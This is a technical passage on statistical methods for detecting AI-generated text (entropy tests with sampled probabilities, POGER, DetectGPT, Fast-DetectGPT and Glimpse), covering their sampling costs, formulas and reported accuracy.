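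In Radvand and colleagues' analysis, the clipped version of the test needs 440 to 726 tokens for a separation of 1. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 330 to 545 English words. The texts that Shi and colleagues collected average 178 words, and many discussion posts, abstracts and short exam answers are also below this range.

No cleverer test can escape the need for text when two authors write alike. A standard result, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, puts a floor under the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate of any test:

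$$\text{false-positive rate} + \text{miss rate} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-ND}$$

where $D$ is the average KL divergence per token. If $D$ is 0.05, the floor for 200 tokens is about 0.00002 and hardly matters. If $D$ is only 0.01, the floor is 0.07, so even a perfect detector with exact knowledge of both authors must make errors that add up to at least 7%.

The exponential guarantee covers only chance variation. If the detector lacks the original prompt, or hidden reasoning changed the model's choices, a longer text only brings the gap closer to the wrong value.

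### How many samples the guarantee needs

Replacing exact probabilities with counts adds another source of error. Radvand and colleagues prove that the test keeps its guarantee if every estimated probability is within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the true one. The number of draws per position that suffices for this is

$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the estimates miss the tolerance. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a separation of 1, $\varepsilon$ must be no more than 0.000000116. The first factor is then about $3.7\times10^{13}$. For a 200-token text and a $\delta$ of 5%, the logarithm is about 9, which gives $3.3\times10^{14}$ draws at each position. At a million draws per second, sampling the whole passage would take about 2,100 years.

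The researchers used at most 1,000 draws in their experiments. For a passage of this length, the same formula implies that 1,000 draws will probably put all 200 estimates within 0.067 of the true probabilities. That is accurate enough for a word with a probability of 0.4 but useless for one with a probability of 0.002.

The requirement is so large because entropy is a sum over the whole vocabulary, and the proof has to hold for every possible distribution, including the worst case. If 50,000 words each have a probability of 0.000000116 and the sample misses all of them, only 0.6% of the distribution is left out, but the entropy falls by 0.09 nats. Real models usually put most of their probability on far fewer words, so a test can work with far fewer draws than the proof requires.

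The bound is a sufficient condition, so it does not imply that a test with 1,000 draws will fail. But with any practical number of draws, the sampled test has no more of a guarantee than the heuristic detectors that Radvand and colleagues criticise, so the case for it depends on experiments.

A small calculation shows what to expect from different numbers of draws. Take the six-word distribution after "The sun" and suppose the model itself writes the next word. With exact probabilities, the average gap between surprise and entropy is zero. With sampled ones, the estimated surprise is slightly too high on average and the estimated entropy is too low, so the model's own text seems not to fit. If a word that never appears gets a floor of $1/(2m)$, the average gaps are:

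| Draws | Average gap for the model's own text | Highest possible surprise for one word |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 7.6 |
| Exact probabilities | 0 | no limit |

The last column shows that with ten draws, a rare word that should score 6.2 nats can score no more than 3.0. Using few draws therefore makes machine text look more human and makes some of the rare words that mark human text harder to detect.

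An operator can correct for a shift that affects every text equally by setting the threshold with the same number of draws. But this shift depends on how many words are plausible at each position. It is larger for an open-ended story than for a list of dates, so one threshold cannot correct for both.

### Results on stories, news and Wikipedia

Radvand and colleagues tested the sampled version with three open models, including Llama 3, on stories, news articles and Wikipedia passages. They drew 10, 100 or 1,000 samples per position and compared the results with those from exact probabilities. A 200-token passage takes 2,000 draws at the lowest setting and 200,000 at the highest.

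Even with 1,000 draws per position, the results depended heavily on the kind of text. The second column below gives the share of machine texts the test caught at a 1% false-positive rate, from the worst of the three models to the best. For comparison, the third column gives the AUROC calculated from those shares, assuming that human and machine scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Text | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | Equivalent AUROC for bell-shaped scores |
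|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.92 to 1.00 | above 0.99 |
| News | 0.71 to 0.96 | 0.98 to above 0.99 |
| Wikipedia | 0.24 to 0.50 | 0.87 to 0.95 |

The test looks good on everything in the AUROC column, but an AUROC of 0.95 is compatible with missing half of all machine-written Wikipedia passages. Radvand and colleagues report a similarly high AUROC for Llama 3 on news, 0.97 in their text and 0.98 in their table. Under the bell-curve assumption, those two figures correspond to catching 63% and 72% of machine texts at 1% false positives, a difference of nine machine texts in every hundred.

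The low detection rates also make a positive result less reliable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submitted texts are machine-written. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test flags nine of the 900 human texts. If the texts are stories, it also catches at least 92 machine texts, so about one in eleven flagged texts is human-written. With Wikipedia-like texts and the weakest of the three results, it catches only 24 machine texts, so more than a quarter of the flagged texts are human-written.

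### Why factual text is hardest

A writer stating a fact has little choice of words. After "The Treaty of Versailles was signed in June", a person and a competent model will both write "1919". The KL divergence at that position is close to zero, so the word is almost no evidence of who wrote it. A story has many more positions where several words would fit, so a person's and a model's choices can differ more. Testing a factual passage is like testing a shorter text, because the evidence comes from the fewer places where several phrasings would do.

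A person who gets facts right can even look more machine-like than the machine. Suppose the model gives the correct year, "1919", a probability of 0.98 and one wrong year the remaining 0.02. The entropy is 0.10 nats. Someone who always writes the correct year has a surprise of 0.02 nats, which is 0.08 below the entropy, while the surprise of the model's own choices equals the entropy on average. Every such position lowers the human writer's score towards the machine side of a one-sided test.

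Training data can add to this effect. Wikipedia is a common source of training text, so its articles can look machine-written for the same reason Shakespeare and the Bible do. At a 1% false-positive rate, a few very predictable human passages are enough to push the threshold so low that the test misses most machine texts, though they barely change the AUROC.

Rare names and numbers cause the opposite problem. The name of an obscure village may have a probability of 0.0001 under the model, whether a person or a machine wrote it, and 1,000 draws will miss it about 90% of the time. The estimated surprise then depends mostly on the floor. Such words add noise to both human and machine passages, which can hide the weak signal from the rest of the text.

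The Wikipedia results are probably a better guide than the story results to university essays in history or biology because, like Wikipedia articles, such essays consist largely of established facts. The results are still only a rough guide, since students' essays are less likely than Wikipedia articles to appear in the training data.

The researchers sampled open models, as Shi and colleagues did in their pilot, so the results show how well counts can replace exact probabilities when the samples come from a known model. They do not measure performance on Claude, Gemini or the newest GPT models.

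### Words with a count of zero

A word that never appears among the draws still needs a finite score, and Radvand and colleagues don't say how they assign one in their sampling experiments. Their proof avoids the problem by requiring enough draws that every word in the passage is drawn at least once, and their analysis of clipping uses exact probabilities. None of the notebooks they list for reproducing their experiments covers the sampling runs.

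Radvand and colleagues point out in the first version that if A's exact probability for a word is zero, A cannot have written a text containing it. This reasoning doesn't hold for sampled counts, because the draws can miss a word that A could still write. The Good–Turing formula is a standard way to estimate the chance of such unseen events. If 15 different words each appear exactly once in 1,000 draws, the estimated chance that the same model's next word is one the draws missed is about 15 in 1,000, or 1.5%. In a passage with 200 positions like this, the chance of at least one zero count is 95%, so a detector that treated a zero as proof of a different author would wrongly reject A as the author of nearly every such passage that A wrote.

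The choice of floor can change whether a passage is classified as human or machine. With 1,000 draws and three missing words in a 200-word passage, lowering the floor from $1/(2m)$ to one in ten billion raises the log-perplexity by more than the gap in the four-word example. A low floor may help separate human from machine text, since people use more rare words, but it also makes the score depend on a few words whose true probabilities nobody has measured.

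The test therefore needs a way to handle words with a count of zero, and adding half a match and half a miss is a reasonable default for the log-perplexity. It also makes sense to record how many words in each passage had a zero count, and to recompute the score with a higher and a lower floor. If the verdict changes, the samples are not enough to determine who wrote the text.

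## Re-sampling only ten words with POGER

POGER ("proxy-guided efficient re-sampling") samples at only ten words, so it needs 1,000 draws per candidate model instead of the 17,800 needed to sample at every word of an average-length text. It can identify the author from a fixed list, such as a person and seven language models, or simply classify the text as human or machine-written.

POGER is not a zero-shot detector. It estimates probabilities without training, but the neural network that uses them to classify a text must be trained on labelled texts by people and by every model on the list. Radvand and colleagues avoid this by sampling at every word and applying a fixed formula.

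### Choosing the ten words

A small open model chooses the words, so this stage uses no draws from the candidate models:

1. GPT-2 Large assigns a probability to each word in the text. If a word consists of several tokens, POGER multiplies their probabilities.
2. POGER drops every word that is too improbable for 100 draws to estimate.
3. It keeps the ten least probable words of those that remain.

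Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a news item GPT-4 wrote that begins "Microsoft has released a batch of security updates". The selected words include "batch", "bumper", "70" and "Internet".

The cut-off in step 2 follows from the standard error of a sampled probability. Shi and colleagues require this error to be at most $\Delta$ times the probability itself:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}} \le \Delta p$$

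Squaring both sides and dividing by $p$ gives $(1-p)/m \le \Delta^2 p$. Solving for $p$ then gives the formula in their paper:

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+m\Delta^2}$$

They set $\Delta$ to 1.2. With 100 draws, the cut-off is $1/(1+100\times1.44)$, or about 0.007.

A permitted error of 120% is generous, since it leaves a word at the cut-off with about a 50% chance of never appearing in the draws. Taking more draws hardly changes this chance, which stays close to $e^{-1/\Delta^2}$ because the cut-off falls as the number of draws rises. Reducing the chance to 5% would mean lowering $\Delta$ to about 0.58, which would raise the cut-off for 100 draws to 0.029.

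Accuracy was best with $\Delta$ between 1.2 and 2.2. At 2.2 the probability cut-off is about 0.002, and a word with that probability has an 81% chance of never appearing in the samples. Stricter settings did worse, which Shi and colleagues attribute to losing the words that best distinguish one author from another. A count of zero is still some evidence, since it suggests that the candidate model rarely uses the word there.

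The derivation concerns a word's probability under the model that POGER is about to sample. That probability is still unknown, so POGER applies the cut-off to GPT-2's probability instead. A word with a probability of 0.01 under GPT-2 passes even if its probability under GPT-4 is only 0.0005, and 100 draws from GPT-4 would then miss it 95% of the time. The cut-off therefore limits the error only to the extent that the two models assign the word similar probabilities.

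### From samples to a verdict

POGER now samples the next word from every candidate model 100 times at each of the ten positions. In the Microsoft example, the text up to the first selected word is "Microsoft has released a". The samples include "new" 37 times, "list" 9 times, "batch" twice and "few" once. The estimate for "batch" is therefore 0.02, with a standard error of 0.014.

With seven candidate models, POGER fills a grid of ten rows and seven columns with negative log-probabilities. The grid takes 7,000 draws, compared with about 124,600 for sampling every word. Shi and colleagues don't say what value they use for a count of zero. The choice probably matters less than it would in a fixed formula, since the network can learn to allow for it.

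The grid doesn't record where the ten words stood or what surrounded them. To restore this information, POGER runs RoBERTa over the whole text and takes its vector for each selected word, which is a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. Another small network converts each row of the grid into a vector of the same length. POGER then combines the two sets of vectors using attention, a standard operation that computes weighted averages:

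$$\text{Att}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

$$F=\text{Att}(L',C,C)\oplus\text{Att}(C,L',L')$$

Here $L'$ contains the ten probability vectors, $C$ contains the ten context vectors, $d$ is their length, and $\oplus$ joins two vectors end to end. For each selected word, the first term averages the context vectors, giving more weight to those that best match the word's probability vector. The second term averages the probability vectors, weighted by how well they match the word's context. A final network converts $F$ into a label.

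Adding a new model to the list takes a lot of work because the network must be retrained. The operator must collect texts from the new model and sample that model at ten words in every existing training text. For a training set as large as the one in the original experiment, about 7,400 texts, this takes at least 7.4 million draws before retraining can begin. Until the network is retrained, POGER will give any text by the new model one of the old labels. Shi and colleagues have published their code, texts and sampled estimates, so anyone who wants to retrain the network on the original list can skip the sampling.

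### Why rare words tell models apart

Language models learn from similar collections of human writing, so they tend to agree about predictable words. If two models assign "of" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.97, the log-probabilities differ by only 0.02 nats. If they assign "bumper" probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05, the difference is 1.6 nats. In 100 draws from each model, the expected counts of "bumper" are one and five, a difference large enough to detect, though not reliably.

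To test this idea, Shi and colleagues trained a simple detector on exact probabilities. Its single attention layer learned how much weight to put on each word. The least probable tenth of the words received more than 30% of the weight, and the weight declined as probability rose. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) also focuses on low-probability words, but uses probabilities from a stand-in model.

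The attention weights are suggestive but not conclusive, because they show which words one network relied on, not how much accuracy it would lose without them. They also cover words that POGER discards. For example, the least probable tenth of a 178-word text is about 18 words. If 15 of these fall below the cut-off, POGER discards them and samples the remaining three, along with seven more predictable words.

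Choosing words with GPT-2 makes sense only if words that are improbable under GPT-2 are also improbable under the candidate models. For each pair of the five open models, Shi and colleagues took the least probable 5% of words under one model and counted how many were among the least probable 20% under the other. The overlap ranged from 72%, for words chosen with GPT-2 and checked against LLaMA-2, to 97%, for words chosen with GPT-J and checked against GPT-2. Unrelated rankings would overlap by 20%. The comparison did not include GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, whose exact probabilities were unavailable.

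The choice of selecting model also made little difference to accuracy. In a small experiment, macro F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 was 85.77 with GPT-2 Large, 85.42 with GPT-Neo 2.7B and 86.14 with LLaMA 7B. Different models appear to assign low probabilities to mostly the same words, even when the probabilities themselves differ. POGER uses the selecting model only to find these words, then measures how rare they are by sampling the candidates.

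### Results with eight possible authors

The main experiment used the full collection of 10,608 texts. They came from the human writers and five open models in the pilot, plus two commercial models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Every model except GPT-2 and GPT-J was instructed to stay within 300 words.

Shi and colleagues grouped texts that shared a prompt, and removed a group if any answer in it was a refusal or was longer than 350 words. They used 70% of the groups for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. Since no prompt appeared in both training and testing, the network could not score well by memorising the topics of particular authors.

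The table shows F1 for four of the eight classes and the macro F1 over all eight. T5-Sentinel, like RoBERTa, is a trained classifier that uses only the text's wording. Sniffer and SeqXGPT take exact probabilities from two open stand-in models, GPT-Neo 2.7B and LLaMA 7B.

| Method | Human | LLaMA-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Macro F1, all eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sniffer | 87.41 | 29.52 | 34.21 | 52.63 | 58.04 |
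| SeqXGPT | 91.67 | 23.64 | 42.10 | 62.40 | 61.02 |
| RoBERTa | 88.24 | 55.47 | 70.63 | 84.13 | 72.71 |
| T5-Sentinel | 87.29 | 67.78 | 75.79 | 79.83 | 77.08 |
| POGER without context | 84.21 | 81.88 | 89.49 | 87.35 | 86.56 |
| POGER | 92.49 | 90.49 | 90.98 | 92.59 | 91.67 |

POGER's macro F1 is 14.6 points above that of T5-Sentinel, the next-best method without access to the source models' probabilities. Most of its advantage comes from telling models apart. On human texts, its lead over SeqXGPT is only 0.8 points. The test set has about 133 human texts, so one or two of them could account for that lead.

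SeqXGPT's low scores on LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 show that a stand-in model's probabilities are little help in identifying which model wrote a text. SeqXGPT's macro F1 was 95.64 with exact probabilities from the five open source models, but fell to 61.02 with stand-in models.

Removing the context component lowers POGER's macro F1 by 5.1 points and its score on human texts by 8.3 points, to the lowest in the table. The ten sampled probabilities therefore separate one model from another well, but on their own they recognise human writing less well than RoBERTa, which uses no sampling. For someone who only needs to know whether a person wrote an essay, the sampling helps less than the macro F1 suggests.

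These F1 scores also don't give a false-positive rate. If precision and recall on human texts were equal, an F1 of 92.49 would mean that POGER labelled about 7.5% of human texts as machine-written, far more than the 1% often used as a limit. Shi and colleagues don't report how many machine texts POGER detects at that limit, and they advise extra checks before any official accusation based on its output.

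Exact probabilities are still better where they are available. A variant called POGER-Mixture, which used them for the five open models and sampled only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reached a macro F1 of 98.11. The score for GPT-3.5 rose from 90.98 to 97.36 even though its own probabilities were still sampled, presumably because the network confused GPT-3.5's texts with those of the open models less often. Some of the gain may come from the exact probabilities covering every word in the text, while the sampled ones covered only ten.

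All seven models wrote their texts at a temperature of 0.7, but Shi and colleagues sampled them at 1.0. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 reduces the chance that the model writes "beautiful" after "The sun" from 0.03 to about 0.012. The machine texts therefore contained fewer rare words than they would have at 1.0, which probably made them easier to distinguish from human writing. The network could learn this pattern because the training and test texts used the same temperature. The experiments don't show how well it would classify texts written at another temperature.

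### Training on one kind of text and testing on another

A university may train a detector on one kind of writing and use it on another. Shi and colleagues simulated this by training on Quora and Reddit answers and testing on essays and news, then swapping the two. The figures are macro F1 over the same eight classes.

| Method | Same kinds of text | Answers, then essays and news | Essays and news, then answers |
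|---|---|---|---|
| Sniffer | 58.04 | 57.50 | 53.16 |
| SeqXGPT | 61.02 | 59.07 | 54.94 |
| RoBERTa | 72.71 | 54.23 | 46.73 |
| T5-Sentinel | 77.08 | 47.23 | 53.19 |
| POGER | 91.67 | 89.00 | 84.19 |

POGER lost 2.7 points when trained on answers and tested on essays and news, and 7.5 in the reverse direction, while RoBERTa lost 18.5 and 26.0. Sniffer and SeqXGPT also lost little, though their scores were lower to begin with. Classifiers that rely on wording seem to learn features of a particular kind of text, whereas a model's probabilities remain informative when the kind of text changes. A smaller training set may explain part of POGER's larger loss in the second direction, since the collection has 6,560 answers but only 4,048 essays and news items.

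POGER's averages include a weaker result on human writing. When it was trained on essays and news and then tested on answers, its F1 for human texts fell to 79.52, compared with 94.48 for SeqXGPT and 84.67 for Sniffer. F1 combines wrongly flagged human texts with missed machine texts, so the score doesn't show which error became more common. Anyone using POGER on a new kind of text should first test it on human examples of that kind.

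This experiment changed the kind of text but kept the same seven models, so it doesn't test whether POGER can recognise text from a model whose text was missing from its training data.

### More words or more draws

With a budget of 1,000 draws per candidate model, POGER can sample a few words accurately or many words roughly. Fewer draws per word also raise the cut-off, which changes which words it can use. The cut-offs below are calculated from the formula with $\Delta$ set to 1.2.

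| Words | Draws per word | Lowest probability allowed | Share of a 178-word text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.007 | 6% |
| 20 | 50 | 0.014 | 11% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.034 | 28% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.065 | 56% |

Shi and colleagues found that POGER performed best with 10 to 50 words, which means 100 to 20 draws per word from a fixed total of 1,000. A precise estimate for a single word is little evidence of who wrote a text. But ten draws per word rule out every word with a probability below 0.065 under GPT-2, including the rare words that POGER depends on. Accuracy varied less when the network also received RoBERTa's context vectors, which partly made up for poor estimates.

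This comparison covered only human texts and the five open models, so the best balance for a commercial model may differ. Re-sampling ten words is cheaper than re-sampling fifty only if the interface can return many answers to one request.

### Later evidence

The seven models in the experiments date from 2019 to 2023. No one appears to have published an independent replication of POGER in 2025 or 2026, or used it as a baseline in any later comparison. Its accuracy on text from current Claude, Gemini and GPT models is therefore unknown.

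Newer work has mostly used other methods. *D&R* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector for models that return only text, but its review of earlier methods does not mention POGER. The detector shuffles the words between punctuation marks, has a language model restore the order, and measures how closely the result matches the original. This takes one request per text, but it too needs a trained classifier.

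Five of POGER's six authors also worked on *PhantomHunter* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later detector for texts from open models that someone has privately fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own data. The paper cites POGER but doesn't include it among its seven baselines. Re-sampling is of little use for this task because an outsider can't send requests to a model on someone else's computer. PhantomHunter instead uses exact probabilities from the open models that the private versions are based on.

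One of their experiments suggests a possible weakness in POGER. After they fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on 11.3 million tokens of scientific abstracts, SeqXGPT's accuracy on the model's texts fell by 41%. POGER processes its probabilities with a network modelled on SeqXGPT's, so it might also fail if a source model changes after that network is trained. Sampling the updated model would give POGER current probabilities, which SeqXGPT did not have in that experiment, but the network would still classify them using patterns learned from the old version.

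The same work shows that a trained detector can recognise text from commercial models without sampling them, using only probabilities from open models. Shi, Yang and colleagues added texts by GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to PhantomHunter's training data, and it then detected 93% of GPT-4o mini's texts and 81% of Claude's at a 1% false-positive rate. It labelled both models' texts "others", so it could not identify which of the two had written a text.

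## Perturbing the text with DetectGPT, and the faster detectors that followed

An open stand-in model gives the probability of every word in a text in a single pass, whereas estimating those probabilities by sampling takes thousands of draws. DetectGPT loses much of its accuracy when it scores text with a stand-in model, but the detectors that followed it are faster and more accurate. One of them, Fast-DetectGPT, uses nearly the same statistic as the entropy test, so it could also work with probabilities estimated by sampling.

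### How DetectGPT scores a text

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, start from a simple prediction. If a language model wrote a passage, small changes should usually make the passage less probable under that model. If a person wrote it, small changes may make it either more or less probable. The detector tests this in five steps:

1. Hide randomly chosen two-word spans until 15% of the words are hidden. In a 300-word text, that is 45 words, or about 22 spans.
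2. Fill the gaps using T5, a Google model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides.
3. Repeat with new random spans until there are 100 changed copies.
4. Compute the log-probability of the original and of every copy under the scoring model.
5. Subtract the copies' average from the original's log-probability, and divide by the copies' standard deviation.

If $x$ is the original text, $\tilde\mu$ the average log-probability of the copies and $\tilde\sigma$ their standard deviation, the score is

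$$d = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}$$

A high score points to the scoring model as the author. Three invented texts of equal length show how this differs from looking at the log-probability alone:

| Text | Original | Average of copies | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written story | −420 | −444 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Machine-written technical report | −520 | −545 | 12.5 | 2.0 |
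| Human-written essay | −510 | −513 | 15 | 0.2 |

The technical report is slightly more surprising than the essay, so no threshold on log-probability could flag both machine texts without also flagging the human one. DetectGPT separates the machine texts from the human one because it compares each text with close variants of it.

Dividing by the standard deviation typically raised AUROC by about 0.02. The paper's pseudocode divides by the square root of the standard deviation, which looks like a misprint because the main text describes dividing by the standard deviation itself. Using the square root would give the story a score of 6.9 instead of 2.0, so anyone reusing a threshold needs to know which version it was set for.

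### Why machine text should lie near a peak

Mitchell and colleagues hypothesize that machine text tends to have a higher log-probability than slightly altered versions of it, while altering human text slightly can raise or lower its log-probability.

The mathematical name for this shape is negative curvature. For a function $f$ of one variable, comparing a point with its neighbours on either side gives

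$$f(x) - \frac{f(x+h)+f(x-h)}{2} \approx -\frac{h^2}{2}f''(x)$$

At the top of a hill, the second derivative $f''$ is negative, so the left side is positive. With many variables, averaging over random steps gives minus half the trace of the Hessian, where the trace is the sum of the second derivatives along each axis. DetectGPT's numerator has the same form, with T5's changes as the random steps.

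Text has no continuous axes, so this is an interpretation of the score, not a proof that it works. It assumes that T5's changes behave like small steps in meaning. Two experiments support that assumption. Detection was poor when Mitchell and colleagues filled the gaps with random words, because nonsense lowers the probability of human and machine text alike. Detection improved with larger versions of T5, which write more plausible replacements.

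Machine-generated text is not necessarily at a hilltop, because a model that draws each word from its distribution does not search for the most probable passage and will sometimes choose an unlikely word. Part of the drop is probably due to the replacements coming from T5, a different model whose choices are less probable under the source model than the source model's own.

### The 2023 results

DetectGPT's main result was an AUROC of 0.95 on fake news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. The best earlier zero-shot method reached 0.81. Mitchell and colleagues tested five open models on news, Wikipedia passages and stories, and DetectGPT was the most accurate zero-shot method in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and text type. Its average AUROC was 0.97 on news and stories and 0.92 on Wikipedia.

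In these tests, the source model also scored the text. This was possible even for some commercial models in early 2023, because GPT-3's API returned log-probabilities for text that users submitted. DetectGPT averaged 0.83 on GPT-3 and Jurassic-2 Jumbo, a model from AI21 Labs, compared with 0.82 for a classifier that OpenAI had trained on millions of GPT-2 texts.

A later variant replaces log-probabilities with ranks. *DetectLLM* (2023) introduced the normalised log-rank perturbation score, or NPR:

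$$\text{NPR} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log r(\tilde x_i)}{\log r(x)}$$

Here $\log r$ is the average logarithm of each word's rank among the model's predictions, $x$ is the original and $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_n$ are the changed copies. The model's first choice has a log-rank of zero, and less expected words have higher values. Changes raise the average log-rank of both human and machine text, but they should raise it more for machine text. If the average rises from 1.0 to 1.3 for a machine text and from 1.5 to 1.6 for a human one, the scores are 1.30 and 1.07. NPR still needs all the changed copies and each word's exact rank, which an interface that reports only a few top candidates can't always supply.

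### Why sampling cannot supply the probabilities

DetectGPT uses the log-probability of complete passages, which a detector that can only sample from the model would have to estimate word by word. Taking 100 samples per word for a 300-word text requires 30,000 draws, and the 100 changed copies require another 3 million. At ten draws a second, one text would take about three and a half days.

Reusing draws hardly helps. Words before the first change have the same preceding text in the copy as in the original, so their estimates can be used for both. But with 22 changes scattered over 300 words, the first comes after about 13 words on average, so reuse saves only about 4% of the draws.

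The estimates would also be least reliable when T5's replacements are much less probable than the original words, which is when DetectGPT's score is high. If a replacement lowers a word's probability from 0.05 to 0.0005, the true drop in log-probability is 4.6 nats. With 100 draws, the replacement will usually have a count of zero, and the measured drop will then depend mostly on the floor.

For these reasons, anyone using DetectGPT on text from a closed model has to score it with a different model. Mitchell and colleagues tested this by having GPT-2, GPT-Neo 2.7B and GPT-J each score text generated by all three. Detection was most accurate when a model scored its own text. When scoring another model's text, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were more accurate on average than the larger GPT-J.

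Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, tested DetectGPT on text from five open models. Its average AUROC fell from 0.955 when the source model scored the text to 0.874 when GPT-Neo did. These averages understate the loss because GPT-Neo was one of the five source models, so its own texts had the same scorer both times. Without those texts, the average fell from 0.949 to 0.847.

### How Fast-DetectGPT avoids the copies

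Changing a word alters the probability of every later word, so DetectGPT's scoring model must process all 100 copies separately. Fast-DetectGPT leaves the text unchanged. At each position, it compares the word in the text with the other words the model could have chosen after the same preceding words. A single pass over the text gives all the next-word probabilities it needs.

The score has the same form as DetectGPT's, but $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$ now describe the alternative words. If one model does all the work, they are

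$$\tilde\mu = \sum_{n}\tilde\mu_n, \qquad \tilde\mu_n = \sum_y p_n(y)\log p_n(y)$$

$$\tilde\sigma^2 = \sum_n\left[\sum_y p_n(y)\big(\log p_n(y)\big)^2 - \tilde\mu_n^2\right]$$

By default the program estimates these by drawing 10,000 alternatives at each position. Unlike re-sampling a commercial model, this takes no further calls to the model, because the program already has the full distribution and draws from it on the user's own machine with one line of code. It can also compute the sums exactly, which gives almost the same accuracy and is about 10% faster.

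Checking the news texts from the five open models took DetectGPT about 22 hours on one graphics processor. Fast-DetectGPT took about four minutes, making it 340 times faster, and was also more accurate. For the four source models other than GPT-Neo, its average AUROC was 0.987 when the source model did the scoring and 0.960 when substitute models did, a much smaller drop than DetectGPT's.

The difference was larger on commercial models. Bao and colleagues tested news, stories and biomedical answers written by ChatGPT and GPT-4, with GPT-Neo as the scoring model throughout.

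| Detector | AUROC on ChatGPT | AUROC on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| DetectGPT | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| NPR | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.96 | 0.91 |

With a stand-in scorer, DetectGPT and NPR made 100 extra passes over each text and still did worse than the plain average log-probability, which needs no changed copies. Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a 1% false-positive rate. Bao and colleagues report that it caught 89% of GPT-4's stories, but at a false-positive rate of up to 10%, which would be far too high for accusing students.

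With stand-ins, Fast-DetectGPT normally uses two models. In the test above, GPT-J supplied the alternative words and GPT-Neo scored them. The expected score then becomes

$$\tilde\mu = \sum_n\sum_y q_n(y)\log p_n(y)$$

where $q$ is GPT-J's distribution and $p$ is GPT-Neo's. Both models must divide text into the same tokens, or the sum has no meaning, which limits the choice of pairs.

### The same statistic as the entropy test

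With a single model, Fast-DetectGPT's numerator is the gap between log-perplexity and entropy in another form. The text's total log-probability is its log-perplexity $\ell$ times minus its length $N$, and $\tilde\mu$ is its average entropy $h$ times minus $N$. Therefore

$$\log p(x) - \tilde\mu = -N\ell + Nh = -N(\ell - h)$$

The four-word example from the entropy test had a gap of 0.18 nats, which gives a numerator of about −0.7. The more predictable version had a gap of −1.06 nats, which gives about +4.2. Because the sign is reversed, a high score indicates machine text, as a low gap does in the entropy test.

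Dividing by $\tilde\sigma$ adjusts the score for length, which the raw gap does not do. If every position in a 200-word text were like the one after "The sun", where a word's surprise has a standard deviation of 0.66 nats, $\tilde\sigma$ would be about 9.3. A score of 3 would then mean that the words were on average only 0.14 nats less surprising than expected under the model.

On the five open models, entropy alone had an average AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, and log-probability alone had 0.87. Measuring the log-probability against the entropy and scaling by the standard deviation raised the average to 0.99. Bao and colleagues had not expected such a simple combination to do so well.

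A detector with only sampling access could compute this score from counts, using the same draws as the entropy test, but the score would have the same bias. Suppose the standard deviation were known exactly and every position in a 200-word text were like the one after "The sun". The bias would then lower the score of the model's own text by about 6.9 with ten draws per word, 1.1 with 100 and 0.1 with 1,000. A threshold set using exact probabilities would therefore fail completely with ten draws but might need little adjustment with 1,000.

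The identity also exposes a disagreement about which kind of text scores near zero. In the entropy test, a model's own text should score about zero and human text should fall below zero, on the more surprising side. Bao and colleagues instead found machine texts near 3 and human texts near 0.

If a model samples from its full distribution at a temperature of 1 and then scores its own text, the numerator must average zero. An average near 3 means the machine texts were more predictable than such samples. Lowering the temperature or removing unlikely words before sampling would produce that result. So would training a chat model on human feedback, which Bao and colleagues suggest as a reason ChatGPT's text was easier to detect than GPT-3's. Human text can average near zero because the scoring model learned from human text, and a well-trained model's expected surprise on such text roughly matches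 its actual surprise.

If a model wrote at full randomness and the scorer were well matched to human prose, the scores of human and machine texts would overlap near zero and separate the two groups poorly. In practice the groups' scores usually differ, but where each group's scores fall varies. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* reports averages of −0.31 for human texts and 1.43 for machine texts over 5,400 pairs. Learning the threshold from real examples is safer than deriving it from theory.

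### Completing a distribution with Glimpse

A stronger scoring model might give better results, but the strongest models are closed. *Glimpse* lets Fast-DetectGPT use a closed model if the provider reports the probability of each word in the submitted text and of a few of the most likely alternatives. Glimpse then estimates the rest of each distribution with a formula.

In the geometric version, the probabilities after the last reported rank $K$ shrink by a constant factor $\lambda$. If $p_K$ is the last reported probability and $p_{\text{rest}}$ is what remains after adding up the reported ones, then

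$$p(k) = p_K\lambda^{k-K}, \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{p_{\text{rest}}}{p_K+p_{\text{rest}}}$$

Suppose an interface reports only the top three words after "The sun", with probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.20. The remainder is 0.15, so $\lambda$ is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43. The next three estimates are:

| Rank | True probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.086 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.037 |
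| 6 | 0.02 | 0.016 |

Smaller values follow, and the whole list adds up to 1. The estimated entropy is 1.50 nats, close to the true 1.45. Ignoring the unreported words would give 1.03. The formula doesn't show which words hold the lower ranks, but entropy depends only on the probabilities.

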